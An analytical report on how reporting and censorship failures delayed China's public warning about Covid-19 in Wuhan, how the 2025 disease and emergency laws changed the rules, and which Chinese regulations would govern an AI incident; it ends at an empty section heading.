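On 24 December doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital took lung fluid from a 65-year-old deliveryman with worsening pneumonia who worked at the city's Huanan Seafood Market. They sent the sample to Vision Medicals, a genomics company in Guangzhou. Three days later the company telephoned instead of sending a written result. "They just called us and said it was a new coronavirus," the hospital's head of respiratory medicine told Caixin (*How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled*, 2020). Another genomics company, BGI, finished sequencing a sample from another Wuhan patient on 29 December and found a virus about 80 percent similar to the one that causes SARS.

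That same day Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor, and a provincial hospital reported seven cases of unexplained pneumonia to the city and provincial health commissions. The date comes from Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024), which draws on Dali Yang's book *Wuhan* (2024). The first three patients belonged to one family and had no known link to the market, so an obvious possibility was that they had infected each other.

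On 30 December, city and provincial investigators reported on the outbreak. They defined a case as a pneumonia patient who had been exposed to the market, or a family member of someone who had. Zhang's first three patients did not fit the definition.

The city health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices that day, asking for details of similar cases and demanding secrecy. Someone leaked them online. Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, the national disease control centre, came across them in group chats that evening, according to Good Authority's *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (2020). He phoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that the city had far more cases than the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission. Its experts were in Wuhan the next day.

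On 31 December the city health commission, with national approval, announced 27 cases and reassured the public that the situation was under control. China also informed the World Health Organization's office in Beijing. A later China CDC study found that 104 people had fallen ill in December, 15 of whom died.

Until the evening of 30 December, knowledge of the outbreak was limited to Wuhan's hospitals, a few private laboratories, and the city and provincial health commissions. The commissions could not publish it, but Article 33 required them to pass it on. Hubei officials maintain that they did so in good time at the end of December. China CDC wrote only that it had "learned of" the outbreak, not that Wuhan had notified it.

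### Why direct reporting failed

After SARS, China built an online network for reporting infectious diseases, intended for outbreaks like this one. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China CDC, told South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* that it cost 730 million yuan. When a hospital entered a case, disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, received it at once. Echowall explains that if one area logged more than five cases of unidentified pneumonia, the system automatically started a check and China CDC sent investigators. Disease control offices in Wuhan had counted 25 such cases by 30 December.

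The network had worked in November 2019, when China CDC alerted the public to an outbreak of plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. More than 8,200 officials had practised tracing a feverish traveller and his fellow passengers in an online drill that July. In early December, Hubei's disease control centre called in officials from across the province and urged them to make Hubei's disease reports the best in the country.

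But the automatic check depended on what hospitals entered, and Wuhan's hospitals seem to have entered none of these cases until 3 January. When a city's hospitals entered no cases, officials in Beijing could not tell from the system whether the city had none or had not reported them.

A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that hospitals had gradually come to ask local health officials before reporting a troublesome infection, apparently to avoid embarrassing local leaders. Some doctors also said they had not known how to log a disease missing from the standard list. That explanation is weaker, because the network had a category for pneumonia of unknown cause and health authorities held regular training on it, most recently in October. If confusion had been the main problem, local disease control staff could have fixed it with a phone call. Instead, on 3 January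 a district disease control official told Wuhan Central Hospital to report these cases only after superiors had given notice.

Officials then made cases harder to report. City and provincial health authorities had to confirm each one, the patient had to test positive, and the patient's samples had to go to Beijing for sequencing. On 9 January another large hospital, Zhongnan, entered two cases anyway. The system confirmed receipt, and then the cases disappeared from it.

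Yang Gonghuan, who had helped to set up the network, said "this of course should have been reported". The network let the hospital report to Beijing without going through the layers of government in between, but the hospital still answered to local officials. The local disease control centres also answered to the health commissions of their own city or district, not to China CDC.

### Reprimands and restrictions

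Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, was one of several doctors who warned colleagues online on 30 December. He had seen a test result from a Beijing laboratory that wrongly reported the SARS virus, and he wrote that seven people from the market had SARS. His advice to take precautions was still right.

The hospital and the city health commission reprimanded Li early the next morning. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours about the pneumonia, and national television broadcast the news the next day. On 3 January the police summoned Li and had him sign a letter that called his message "illegal".

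The 2007 emergency law gave them little support. Article 54 banned false information about an emergency without mentioning intent, but Article 65 punished only people who made it up or knew it was false, and Li had a laboratory report.

Li caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. Public anger led the National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, to send a team to Wuhan. In March the commission called the police letter improper and accepted that Li had meant to help colleagues protect themselves, according to China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020). The Wuhan police withdrew the letter and apologised to the family. Taiwan News reported that a deputy chief received a demerit and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition. The commission recommended action only over one police substation's conduct, although state television had broadcast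 the punishment of the eight nationwide. In an accompanying statement, the commission accused "hostile forces" of turning Li, a Party member, into an anti-system hero.

On 1 January an official at Hubei's health commission phoned a genomics company and ordered it to stop testing Wuhan samples and destroy those it had, an employee told Caixin. Two days later the National Health Commission ordered institutions not to publish anything about the disease. It also told laboratories to hand their samples to designated institutions or destroy them, but the order, which Caixin saw, did not name any.

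According to Chinascope, a commission official, Liu Dengfeng, later confirmed that unauthorised laboratories had been told to destroy samples, and gave biological safety as the reason. That is a fair reason to take an unknown virus away from an ordinary laboratory, but it does not explain the ban on publishing. On 4 January central Party authorities also told the media to rely on official information and not to link the outbreak to SARS, according to a directive printed in China Digital Times' *Minitrue Diary, January 4, 2020* (2020).

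Beijing had therefore begun to restrict information within five days of learning about the outbreak, before it had much reason to think Wuhan had misled it.

On 5 January a team in Shanghai led by Zhang Yongzhen sequenced the virus's whole genome from a Wuhan sample. Zhang warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. The next day China CDC raised its internal response to level II without announcing it. Health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a Chinese scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to the Associated Press's *Toxic*. Zhang's team published the genome on 11 January, before any government body did.

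### Twelve days without new cases

From 5 to 17 January, China CDC registered no new cases from local officials, according to internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press (*China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days*, 2020). During this period, hundreds of patients were turning up at hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. Wuhan and Hubei were also holding their annual political meetings, when local leaders and the media like to present a year of achievements.

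| January | What some doctors or officials knew | What the authorities told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Zhongnan Hospital had found a family of three with a SARS-like virus and no link to the market | Wuhan had 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
| 7–9 | The top Party leadership had discussed the outbreak | A new coronavirus was the cause |
| 11–12 | Medical staff in Wuhan were falling ill, and a Hong Kong team in Shenzhen had confirmed the virus in six members of one family | Wuhan had 41 confirmed cases, no new ones since 3 January and no infected medical staff |
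| 14–15 | The health minister had told provinces to prepare for a pandemic | The risk of sustained spread between people was low |

Wuhan's definition of a case largely explains the reassuring numbers. The market closed on 1 January. If only people with a link to the market could count as cases, new cases were bound to stop within a couple of weeks, however fast the virus was spreading elsewhere in the city. Officials then cited the lack of new cases as evidence that the virus was not spreading.

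The definition also affected where patients were treated. From 4 January the city moved patients with a market link to Jinyintan, its infectious disease hospital. It left people who had the same symptoms but no link to the market in general hospitals, where they could infect staff and other patients.

The National Health Commission could have widened the definition, but it relied on experts who in turn relied on Wuhan. Xu Jianguo, the head of the commission's first team, told a Hong Kong newspaper on 6 January that there was no chance of the virus spreading widely over the Lunar New Year. A second team arrived on 8 January and found no clear signs of spread between people. A China CDC study in the New England Journal of Medicine later showed that more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had caught the virus by the end of that team's stay. Local officials told one visiting epidemiologist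 that the illness was little worse than seasonal flu. According to *Wuhan*, Cheng's (2026) review of Yang's book, the national experts had neither the authority nor the access to intervene effectively.

The false reassurance also spread abroad. The World Health Organization's 12 January notice, *COVID-19* (2020), was based on information from the National Health Commission. It stated that no health workers were infected and that the organization was "reassured of the quality of the ongoing investigations".

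### From the teleconference to the lockdown

On 13 January Thailand confirmed that a traveller from Wuhan had the virus. Wuhan's case criteria and reporting rules did not apply in Thailand, and the case prompted the central government to escalate its response, which reports from Wuhan's own doctors had not done.

The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. A memo obtained by the Associated Press records that Ma conveyed instructions from Xi Jinping, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, but not what the instructions were. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. The memo added that "clustered cases suggest that human-to-human transmission is possible" and that the risk of spread was high because of New Year travel.

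The authorities then took many measures in private. On 15 January, China CDC raised its internal emergency response to level I, the highest. Provinces received 63 pages of instructions, marked "not to be publicly disclosed", on finding and isolating patients. Beijing distributed test kits and loosened the criteria for confirming a case. It also told Hubei to check temperatures at transport hubs and cut down on large gatherings. *China's Mid-January 2020 'Patriotic Health Campaign'* describes a national hygiene drive launched on 14 January. The drive's founding document presented it as a routine effort against seasonal infections and did not connect it to a specific virus.

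Li Qun, the head of China CDC's emergency centre, told state television on 15 January that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. That day the centre put Li in charge of preparing its level I plans. Wuhan went ahead with a banquet for tens of thousands of people, which it could have cancelled under either law.

Once the tests and looser criteria arrived, the city's daily count of new cases rose from 4 to 17 to 136 in three days. The virus could not have spread that much faster overnight, so most of the increase must have come from officials searching properly for cases for the first time.

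On 19 January a new expert team that included the SARS specialist Zhong Nanshan told senior officials in Beijing that the situation was grim. On the evening of 20 January, Zhong announced on national television that the virus passed between people and had infected 14 medical staff. The same day, Xi made his first public comments on the outbreak, and the State Council approved the strictest disease controls, which gave local governments a clear legal basis for isolating people.

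Hubei activated its level II response on 21 January, and its leaders attended a New Year gala. By then the virus met the 2006 health emergency plan's test for the top grade. The province moved to level I on 24 January, a day after Wuhan was shut.

On the afternoon of 22 January, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, approved closing the exits from Wuhan and the rest of Hubei. At about 2:30 the next morning, Wuhan's command centre announced that the city would close at 10 am, and roughly 500,000 people left in the hours between. The command centre issued the notice in the city's name, although by law the decision belonged to the State Council and in practice Xi had made it.

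### The mayor's account and Xi's

Mayor Zhou Xianwang admitted in an interview with state television on 27 January that Wuhan had disclosed information late and had not made good use of what it knew. Zhou defended the city by saying that this was an infectious disease and that "as a local government, we can only disclose information after being authorized" (translated in China Daily's *Wuhan mayor says will resign if it helps control outbreak*). Caixin's *Wuhan Mayor Offers to Resign Over Coronavirus Response* (2020) noted that Zhou did not say when the city had first reported the outbreak to its superiors.

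Zhou was right about the law on publication, but his defence covers little else. The city needed no authorisation to enter cases in the national network or to stop punishing doctors. It also published several statements in January, so it could get approval for reassuring news. Much of the argument depends on whether the city ever asked to publish something more alarming and, if so, who refused, but neither side has released any such request.

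In mid-February, the Party journal Qiushi published a speech Xi had given on February 3. In the English version, *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (Qiushi, 2020), Xi said that "on January 7, I set requirements for disease prevention and control" at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body. The Japan Times (2020) interpreted the release as an attempt to calm public anger by showing that Xi had been in charge.

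It also showed that the top leadership knew about the outbreak 13 days before the public heard about human-to-human transmission. The Party has not published the requirements. They may have called for openness or for avoiding panic before the New Year, and these would support quite different conclusions about the following two weeks.

The central leadership blamed Hubei. It dismissed two health officials there and later the Party secretaries of the province and of Wuhan. Yang recounts that in February Xi criticised "confusion and disorder" in some localities. The National Health Commission insisted that China had published information in an "open, transparent, responsible and timely manner".

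### Who was to blame

Most of the evidence against Wuhan and Hubei concerns the weeks before Beijing took over. Local officials left the network unused, required hospitals to get permission to report, and kept a definition that excluded the most worrying patients. They had the usual reasons to keep bad news from superiors, and the political meetings gave them another. In *Dali Yang*, an interview about the book, Peaple (2024) asked how those meetings affected events, and Yang replied that everyone may have understood what was expected without an explicit order.

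The central government had people in Wuhan from 31 December, so local concealment cannot explain everything. The Associated Press could not establish whether local officials had failed to report the missing cases or national officials had failed to record them. The Hong Kong microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung, who led the Shenzhen team, told Caixin that he had informed disease control offices at every level, including Beijing, about the infected family. The family's cases were also missing from the national figures, even though Shenzhen is in a different province from Wuhan.

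The case that central authorities withheld information is strongest for 14 to 20 January. The National Health Commission knew that the virus was probably spreading between people and had the legal power to announce this, but it told the provinces and not the public.

Some experts defend the decision. Ray Yip, who once headed the US disease control agency's office in China, thought Chinese officials were doing the right thing even if they weren't saying it, and that waiting until the 20th was "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, pointed out that health officials who raise the alarm too early lose credibility and may struggle to mobilise people later. That would be a good reason to announce cautiously that the virus might be spreading between people, but it is a poor reason to tell television viewers, on the day China CDC went to its highest level of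 response, that the risk was low.

The science was also uncertain, particularly in the first week of January. Most of the early patients did have a link to the market, and SARS had come from animals sold for food. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders had expected the outbreak to die out, as bird flu clusters had. Yang told Peaple that some leading experts wanted a narrow case definition because it was flu season and a broad one would have meant testing too many people.

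That would excuse a definition that lasted only a few days. But evidence against it arrived almost daily, beginning on 29 December with the family Zhang Jixian had treated, and clinicians were worried enough to put on protective clothing. Testing a few dozen patients with no link to the market would have largely answered the question. China had the laboratories to do it, but some of them had just received orders to stop. The uncertainty was genuine at first, but by the second week of January officials were partly responsible for it.

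Yang's own explanation is fragmented authoritarianism, political scientists' term for a system in which power looks centralised but many bodies with different superiors and interests share the authority to act. On 19 January, when Wuhan's authorities and the National Health Commission could both see that things were going badly, the Wuhan authorities declared that they had done well under the commission's leadership. The commission replied that it too had done well, and that the main responsibility was local. Each was preparing to blame the other, and both could cite the law in their defence.

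On this view, the problem was that nobody had both the knowledge and the authority. Wuhan's doctors had the knowledge but lacked the authority, and the National Health Commission, which had the authority, for a while received only filtered information. This explanation fits the period from 31 December to 13 January better than the others, since local officials controlled the information, national officials controlled publication, and each could reasonably claim to be waiting for the other. It does not fit the following week, when the commission had both the knowledge and the authority but stayed silent.

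Until 30 December the blame belongs mostly to local health officials, and after 14 January mostly to the central authorities. In the two weeks between, both contributed to the failure, and the rules made it easy for them to do so. The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response* reports that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international group that reviewed the pandemic for the World Health Organization, found in January 2021 that both local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully.

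China told the World Health Organization about the outbreak within days of the first hospital reports, an improvement on SARS, which officials had hidden for months. The Jamestown Foundation's *The State Response to a Mystery Viral Outbreak in Central China* (2020) judged at the time that the authorities were far more forthcoming than in 2003, but much of the evidence that they were still withholding information came out later.

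### What earlier action might have saved

The New York Times investigation cites a study, co-written by an expert at Wuhan's disease control centre, which found that aggressive action a week earlier could have cut infections in China by two-thirds. Another study estimated that acting three weeks earlier could have cut them by 95 percent.

Both figures follow from exponential growth. If infections double every *d* days, and the final total is proportional to the number of infections when controls begin, starting controls *t* days earlier reduces the total by 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*). A two-thirds cut from starting seven days earlier implies a doubling time of about 4.4 days, and a 95 percent cut from starting 21 days earlier implies about 4.9. With either doubling time, the six days between the teleconference and Zhong's announcement account for roughly 60 percent of the infections in that first wave.

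The calculation assumes that the earlier measures would have been as strict as the real ones and that people would have obeyed them just as well. An announcement on 14 January without a lockdown would have achieved less, although Yang thinks the mere mention of a SARS-like virus would have sent people in Wuhan looking for masks. The estimates also cover only China, so they do not show how many infections would have been avoided in other countries, many of which did little with the warning they got.

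Reaching the 95 percent figure would have required much more of officials than reaching the two-thirds figure. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan had announced 27 cases and no deaths. Hardly any government would have sealed off 11 million people on that basis, and Yang agrees that it would not have been possible. Short of a full lockdown, officials could have tested patients without a market link, protected hospital staff and closed off individual neighbourhoods, and most of this needed no permission from Beijing. Yang's book concludes, in a passage that Ran quotes in *Wuhan*, that without censorship there would have been "a real and non-trivial chance of containing the initial outbreak". Nobody can reliably estimate that chance, because it depends on how many people had already carried the virus out of the city by the time the first notices leaked.

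## Public health reporting and warning law since Wuhan

In January 2020 Wuhan and Beijing could each cite the law to defend their silence, because two statutes conflicted over who could warn the public. China's legislature has since removed the conflict. It revised the infectious disease law on 30 April 2025, and the revision took effect on 1 September. On 12 September it passed a new Public Health Emergency Response Law, which took effect on 1 November.

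The revision took five years. The National Health Commission published a draft in October 2020, but the State Council did not approve a version until July 2023, after China had abandoned its zero-Covid policy. Yang thinks the draft stalled mainly because China's Covid-19 controls were still changing. When Wang Hesheng, the head of the national disease control agency, presented the bill in October 2023, he conceded that the pandemic had exposed shortcomings in monitoring, early warning, treatment and emergency supplies.

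In an epidemic, the infectious disease law applies first. The new emergency law covers what that law does not, and the general Emergency Response Law covers the rest.

### The national disease control agency

China created the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration in May 2021. It ranks just below a ministry and belongs to the National Health Commission, which gave up its disease control and health supervision bureaus to form it. The agency has 170 administrative posts, compared with the commission's 464, according to Yang.

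Local governments were slow to set up matching disease control bureaus. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan had told officials to keep working under the old arrangements during the transition. Hubei opened its bureau only in May 2023, and the last local bureaus were in place by September 2024.

The bureaus are government departments, while the disease control centres, including China CDC, are the technical institutions that trace cases and test samples. In 2020 a local centre answered to its local health commission. Article 10 of the revised infectious disease law now requires the national agency to "lead" the professional work of centres at every level, not just guide it. Each province's monitoring plan also needs the agency's approval.

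But local governments still pay for local disease control, and the law does not give the agency power over appointments at the centres. The head of Wuhan's centre would now take professional instructions from Beijing, while the city would still fund the centre.

### Reporting under the two laws

| | Infectious disease law | Public Health Emergency Response Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report, and how fast | Hospitals, disease control centres and blood banks: online within two hours for a new or unexplained disease (Article 45) | Hospitals online, and laboratories to their local disease control centre, within two hours; anyone else immediately (Articles 30 and 31) |
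| Reports past the local government | Hospitals and centres report online; local health departments inform national authorities directly (Articles 45 and 49) | The same, and a county government may also skip a level (Articles 13, 30 and 33) |
| Who may warn the public | Disease control centres issue health risk alerts; governments from the county up issue warnings (Article 53) | Governments from the county up (Article 35) |
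| Reports that prove wrong | No legal liability (Article 51) | No legal liability (Article 32) |

Once a hospital has entered a case, the local disease control centre has two hours to check it and report it to the local health and disease control departments and to the disease control centre one level up. Those departments must then immediately inform the local government, their counterparts one level up, and both national authorities. Under these deadlines, the national authorities should have a checked report about four hours after a doctor recognises the disease.

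Much of this predates the 2025 revision, which wrote existing rules on online reporting into statute and expanded them (Changhao, 2025). The ban on interfering with a report is new, and it matters because Wuhan's hospitals already had a duty to report in 2019 but asked local officials for permission instead.

The infectious disease law punishes hospitals that conceal cases more heavily than local governments that tell them to do so. The hospital can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, and in serious cases the doctors responsible can lose their licences. The local government faces official criticism and an order to correct its conduct, and individual officials face discipline only in serious cases. The new emergency law provides for discipline whether or not the case is serious, but the infectious disease law takes precedence in an epidemic, so officials could argue for the milder rule.

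The national agency is also trying to depend less on what hospitals choose to report. Article 44 calls for the automatic collection of diagnoses and test results from hospital computers. Monitoring rules issued in December 2025 add fever clinic visits, online medicine sales, public hotlines and online opinion, as Yang describes. These sources could reveal a large rise in pneumonia even if no hospital reported it. They would be much less useful for spotting 25 unusual cases in flu season, about the number Wuhan had when the notices leaked.

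Since February 2026, the first people to report a major outbreak can each receive up to 10,000 yuan, according to a bulletin from the National Medical Center for Infectious Diseases (2026). National authorities will also publicly praise areas that detect outbreaks quickly, which gives local leaders an incentive to report them. Provinces check the claims, but local authorities announce the recipients and arrange the rewards, so a doctor may have to collect the money from the city whose outbreak they reported.

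Both laws protect people and institutions whose reports turn out to be false alarms. The articles do not mention good faith, but separate provisions punish anyone who deliberately makes up information. The protection covers legal liability, so it may not stop a hospital from reprimanding a doctor or moving them to a worse job. It also applies to reports, and a message to the public may not count as one.

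### Who may now speak to the public

A disease control centre can publish a health risk alert without a decision by the local government. A formal warning takes longer because the centre recommends it, the health and disease control departments consult experts, and the local government then decides whether to issue it. The local government must inform the level of government above it when it issues the warning, but does not need approval first.

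Hospitals have two hours to report, while governments only have to decide on a warning "promptly". Under the new emergency law, officials who fail to issue a warning face discipline only if the harm spreads as a result.

During an outbreak, Article 57 of the infectious disease law requires disease control bureaus at the county level and above to publish the name of the disease, where it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. If the outbreak crosses a provincial border, the national agency must publish this information.

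### The first cluster, 24–29 December 2019

On 27 December Vision Medicals phoned Wuhan Central Hospital to say that a patient had a new coronavirus. Today the hospital would have two hours to enter the case online, and the company would have two hours to tell its local disease control centre in Guangzhou. Officials in Guangzhou had no reason to protect Wuhan's leaders, and they would have to inform Beijing once their centre had checked the report.

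The law would therefore require an earlier alert to the central government. If everyone had obeyed it, Beijing would have known three days before Gao Fu of China CDC found the leaked notices. At the growth rates implied by the studies of earlier action, this would have prevented somewhat more than a third of first-wave infections, but only if every later step had also come three days sooner.

It is less certain that the hospital would have obeyed the law. The district official who told it on 3 January to wait for permission would now be acting illegally, but the hospital's managers would still have to work with that official afterwards. The company's duty to report looks like the more useful change because it involves people outside the city.

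Before 27 December, even the hospital's duty to report would have been unclear, because one man with severe pneumonia in winter is not obviously the first sign of a new disease. The two-hour reporting period starts only when someone recognises that he is.

The law would have allowed, but not required, a public warning at this stage. Wuhan's disease control centre could have published an alert about unexplained pneumonia. Under Article 65, the city could also have applied the strictest disease controls before anyone had identified the virus, a decision that previously belonged to the State Council. The province could have cancelled these controls at once if it thought they were inappropriate.

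### The leaked notices, 30–31 December 2019

The city health commission could probably still demand secrecy from hospitals, as it did in its notices of 30 December. Both laws ban interference with reports to the authorities, but neither bans officials from telling hospital staff not to talk to the public. The person who leaked the notices would still have no specific protection.

The new rules' protection for false alarms would probably not cover Li Wenliang, because he wrote to colleagues online, and under Article 48 people report suspected cases to a disease control centre, a hospital or a disease control bureau. His better defence would be that he had a laboratory result, since both laws punish only people who "deliberately" make up or spread false information. The penalty for an individual is normally a warning and a fine of at most 1,000 yuan. But both laws also allow punishment under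 the public order law, so the police could still summon him before considering his intentions.

The city's legal position has changed much more. Wuhan announced its first cases with national approval. Today its disease control bureau would have to publish confirmed and suspected cases during an outbreak, and Article 57 does not require it to get approval first. The mayor's defence that a local government needs authorisation to disclose an epidemic would no longer hold.

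Publishing suspected cases would help only if officials counted them honestly. The two laws do not prevent officials from using a narrow case definition like Wuhan's, so a city could publish figures that are accurate under its definition but still mislead readers.

Officials in Beijing should at least find out sooner. Gao saw the leaked notices by chance, but the monitoring rules of December 2025 make searching for such signals routine. The rules do not help the people who leak the information.

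### The days before 20 January 2020

By 14 January the National Health Commission already suspected that the virus was spreading between people, so faster reporting would not have solved the problem. The important question for that week is whether the law would have required anyone to tell the public.

Wuhan would have had more freedom to act. It could have issued its own warning and, if it judged the epidemic to be a major one, cancelled the banquet for tens of thousands of people. It would have had to inform the province at the same time, but would no longer have needed the province's consent.

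The national agency would also have had to publish case numbers, because the Hong Kong team in Shenzhen had found an infected family and the outbreak had therefore reached a second province. Under Article 38 of the new emergency law, a government that starts an emergency response must also announce it. But China CDC's move to level I on 15 January was an internal response by a technical institution, so it might still be able to keep the same step secret today.

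The most important information at the time was that the virus could pass from person to person. Article 57's list of facts that officials must publish does not include how a disease spreads. The list is open-ended, so officials could publish this too, but an agency that wanted to avoid the subject could publish every listed fact without mentioning it.

Neither law explicitly forbids a central order like the 3 January order, which told institutions not to publish anything about the disease. Such an order would conflict with a city's duty to release case numbers, but Article 57 also lets the national agency write the detailed rules on publication.

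The new laws would therefore permit Wuhan to raise the alarm earlier and require national officials to publish more, but nobody would have a practical way to enforce them against the central leadership. The health commission answers to the State Council, so if the leadership had decided to wait, nobody above the commission would have punished it for waiting.

### Whether the power to publish has moved

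Changhao describes a real transfer of power to lower governments, which brings the infectious disease law into line with the Emergency Response Law. In China Daily's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025), Wang Yue, a professor of medical ethics and law at Peking University, said the new public health emergency law's reporting provisions "encourage proactive reporting". Wang was talking about reports to higher governments, which were only part of the problem in Wuhan.

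Yang is more doubtful, arguing that the reforms have made the Party-state more capable without making health experts independent of it. The national agency's rules require it to uphold the Party's centralised leadership over disease control. Yang still expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled Covid-19, especially after the first phase. He concludes that in the uncertain early days the reforms "reduce risk without removing it".

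Changhao is right about what the statute allows, but the National Emergency Plan still leaves announcements about the worst emergencies to the province or a central department. Although the statute ranks higher in law, a mayor whose career depends on the Party will probably follow the plan. A county can now announce an ordinary outbreak of a known disease by itself, but someone more senior probably still decides whether to announce a frightening new one.

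### Evidence since 2023

There is little direct evidence of how the new system performs, though routine publication seems to work. In February 2026 the national agency reported 1,898,294 cases of notifiable diseases and 1,930 deaths for January. A public risk assessment for July 2026, *2026年7月中国需关注的突发公共卫生事件风险评估* (2026), drew on experts from provincial disease control centres and covered the risk of travellers bringing in Ebola and of dengue and chikungunya spreading locally. These diseases already have names and tests, and a local official has little reason to hide an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would report a new disease in their own area.

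Exercises have been the closest thing to a test of how the system would handle the early days of an outbreak. In 2024 the agency asked local health authorities to give priority to drills on clusters of unexplained pneumonia, and areas around the country held them. Drills can show whether staff know which form to fill in and whom to call, but not whether a hospital will report against the wishes of local leaders, because reporting an imaginary outbreak puts nobody's job at risk. The national drill of July 2019 had even used an imported novel coronavirus as its scenario, a few months after Gao Fu said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again.

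## Which Chinese rules cover an AI incident

China rewrote its epidemic laws after an epidemic, but it has had no comparable AI disaster. An official facing one would have to rely mostly on rules written for hacking, data leaks and banned content.

### One mention in the national plan

The National Emergency Plan mentions AI once, in Section 3.2.1, which lists what authorities are to monitor. "Artificial intelligence security" comes last on the list, after financial anomalies and network data security. The monitoring is meant to help authorities catch early signs of trouble and propose warnings.

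Section 1.3 of the plan lists the types of emergency and classes cyber incidents as accidents, but does not mention AI. The plan makes the CAC the lead department for cyber incidents but does not name one for AI.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the list. They argue that China "classifies AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters", and that putting AI near earthquakes and infectious diseases shows that officials are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They define a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

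The list is weak evidence for this. It also includes traffic conditions, the movement of people, and objects in space, none of which is a class of emergency. Officials watch traffic because it can lead to an emergency, and the drafters presumably included AI for the same reason. The list does not indicate how bad the drafters think an AI incident could get.

Zhang and colleagues still have a point, because Chinese officials do seem to take AI catastrophes seriously, though they have not given them their own class in the national plan. Section 1.3 of the plan gives the main types of emergency and leaves room for others, so an AI incident that killed people would count as an emergency under the plan's general definition. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, is better evidence of official thinking. It calls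 for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and for timely action on risks to human survival.

An AI incident therefore has no grading standard or lead department of its own, so someone must first decide which existing type of emergency it is. If it involves computers and nobody has died, it will usually count as a cyber incident.

### Grades and warnings for cyber incidents

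The main plan for cyber incidents is the *国家网络安全事件应急预案*, which the Party's central cyberspace office issued in 2017. It uses the usual four incident grades but defines them by damage to systems and data, not by number of deaths. An incident is especially serious if, for example, important networks suffer large-scale paralysis, or if the theft of state secrets or key data poses an especially serious threat to national security.

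Each response level corresponds to one incident grade, so the two scales move together, unlike in the general emergency law.

| Decision | Who takes it under the 2017 plan |
|---|---|
| Blue, yellow or orange warning | A province or central ministry, for its own area or sector |
| Red warning, or one covering several provinces or sectors | The national cybersecurity emergency office, which is part of the CAC |
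| Level II response | The province or ministry concerned |
| Level I response | The central authorities, with a national headquarters taking command |

The national headquarters works under the Party's central cyberspace commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A province can use all its own resources to respond to an attack, but it cannot raise the country to level I.

Cities and counties have no role in issuing these warnings. The Cybersecurity Law likewise assigns public warnings about cyber risks to government departments at the provincial level and above. This conflicts with the counties' general duty to warn of accidents, much as the old disease law did in Wuhan. The legislature has since fixed the conflict only for diseases. A mayor who learned of a dangerous AI system would therefore have good legal grounds for waiting to warn the public.

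The Cybersecurity Law also limits private researchers. It requires anyone who publishes information about system vulnerabilities, viruses or attacks to follow state rules on such disclosures.

### Reporting deadlines

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They set a deadline for reporting any incident graded relatively serious or worse, and the deadline depends on who runs the network.

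| Who runs the network | First report | If the incident is serious or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids | To the department that protects the sector and to the police, within 1 hour | That department tells the CAC and the public security ministry within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and government bodies, and organisations they manage | To their own department's cyberspace office, within 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
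| Everyone else, including most AI companies | To the provincial cyberspace office, within 4 hours | The province tells the CAC within 1 hour |

News of a serious incident at an ordinary AI company should therefore reach the CAC within five hours of its discovery. This is slightly slower than for a new disease but faster than for a serious workplace accident.

This route also bypasses the county and the city. A developer in Hangzhou would report to Zhejiang province, so local officials who depend on the company for taxes and prestige would have less chance to soften the news. The company still has to tell the local government under the general emergency law if the incident amounts to an emergency. But the province no longer has to rely on the county alone for the news, and that reliance was the main weakness of the direct reporting discussed earlier.

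The tests for a relatively serious incident include a leak of personal data on at least a million people and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Companies must follow their first report with a full one within 72 hours and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. A leak reaches the top grade if it affects at least 100 million people, according to the law firm Han Kun's guide to data incidents (2026).

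According to Han Kun, a company must separately report crimes such as illegal intrusion to the local police within 24 hours. Financial firms may have only one hour to make their first report to regulators. If the cause is a security flaw in a product, the company has two days to report it to the industry ministry's vulnerability platform. The industry ministry has its own plan for data security incidents, under which its internal cyber leadership group directs the response. A company whose model is stolen could therefore have to report to the provincial cyberspace office, the police and the industry ministry, each with a different deadline.

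Companies that report late or falsely face penalties. Under the revised Cybersecurity Law, fines for the most serious violations can reach 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual. Prompt and honest reporting can reduce or remove the penalty for the incident itself, which gives companies a better incentive to report than most local officials have.

The measures still leave gaps for AI incidents. They define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them. A model that gives a user dangerous help while its servers run normally has not harmed any of these. The measures also cover only networks in China. If a criminal abroad downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital must report the attack, but the developer may not have to.

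### TC260's guide for generative AI

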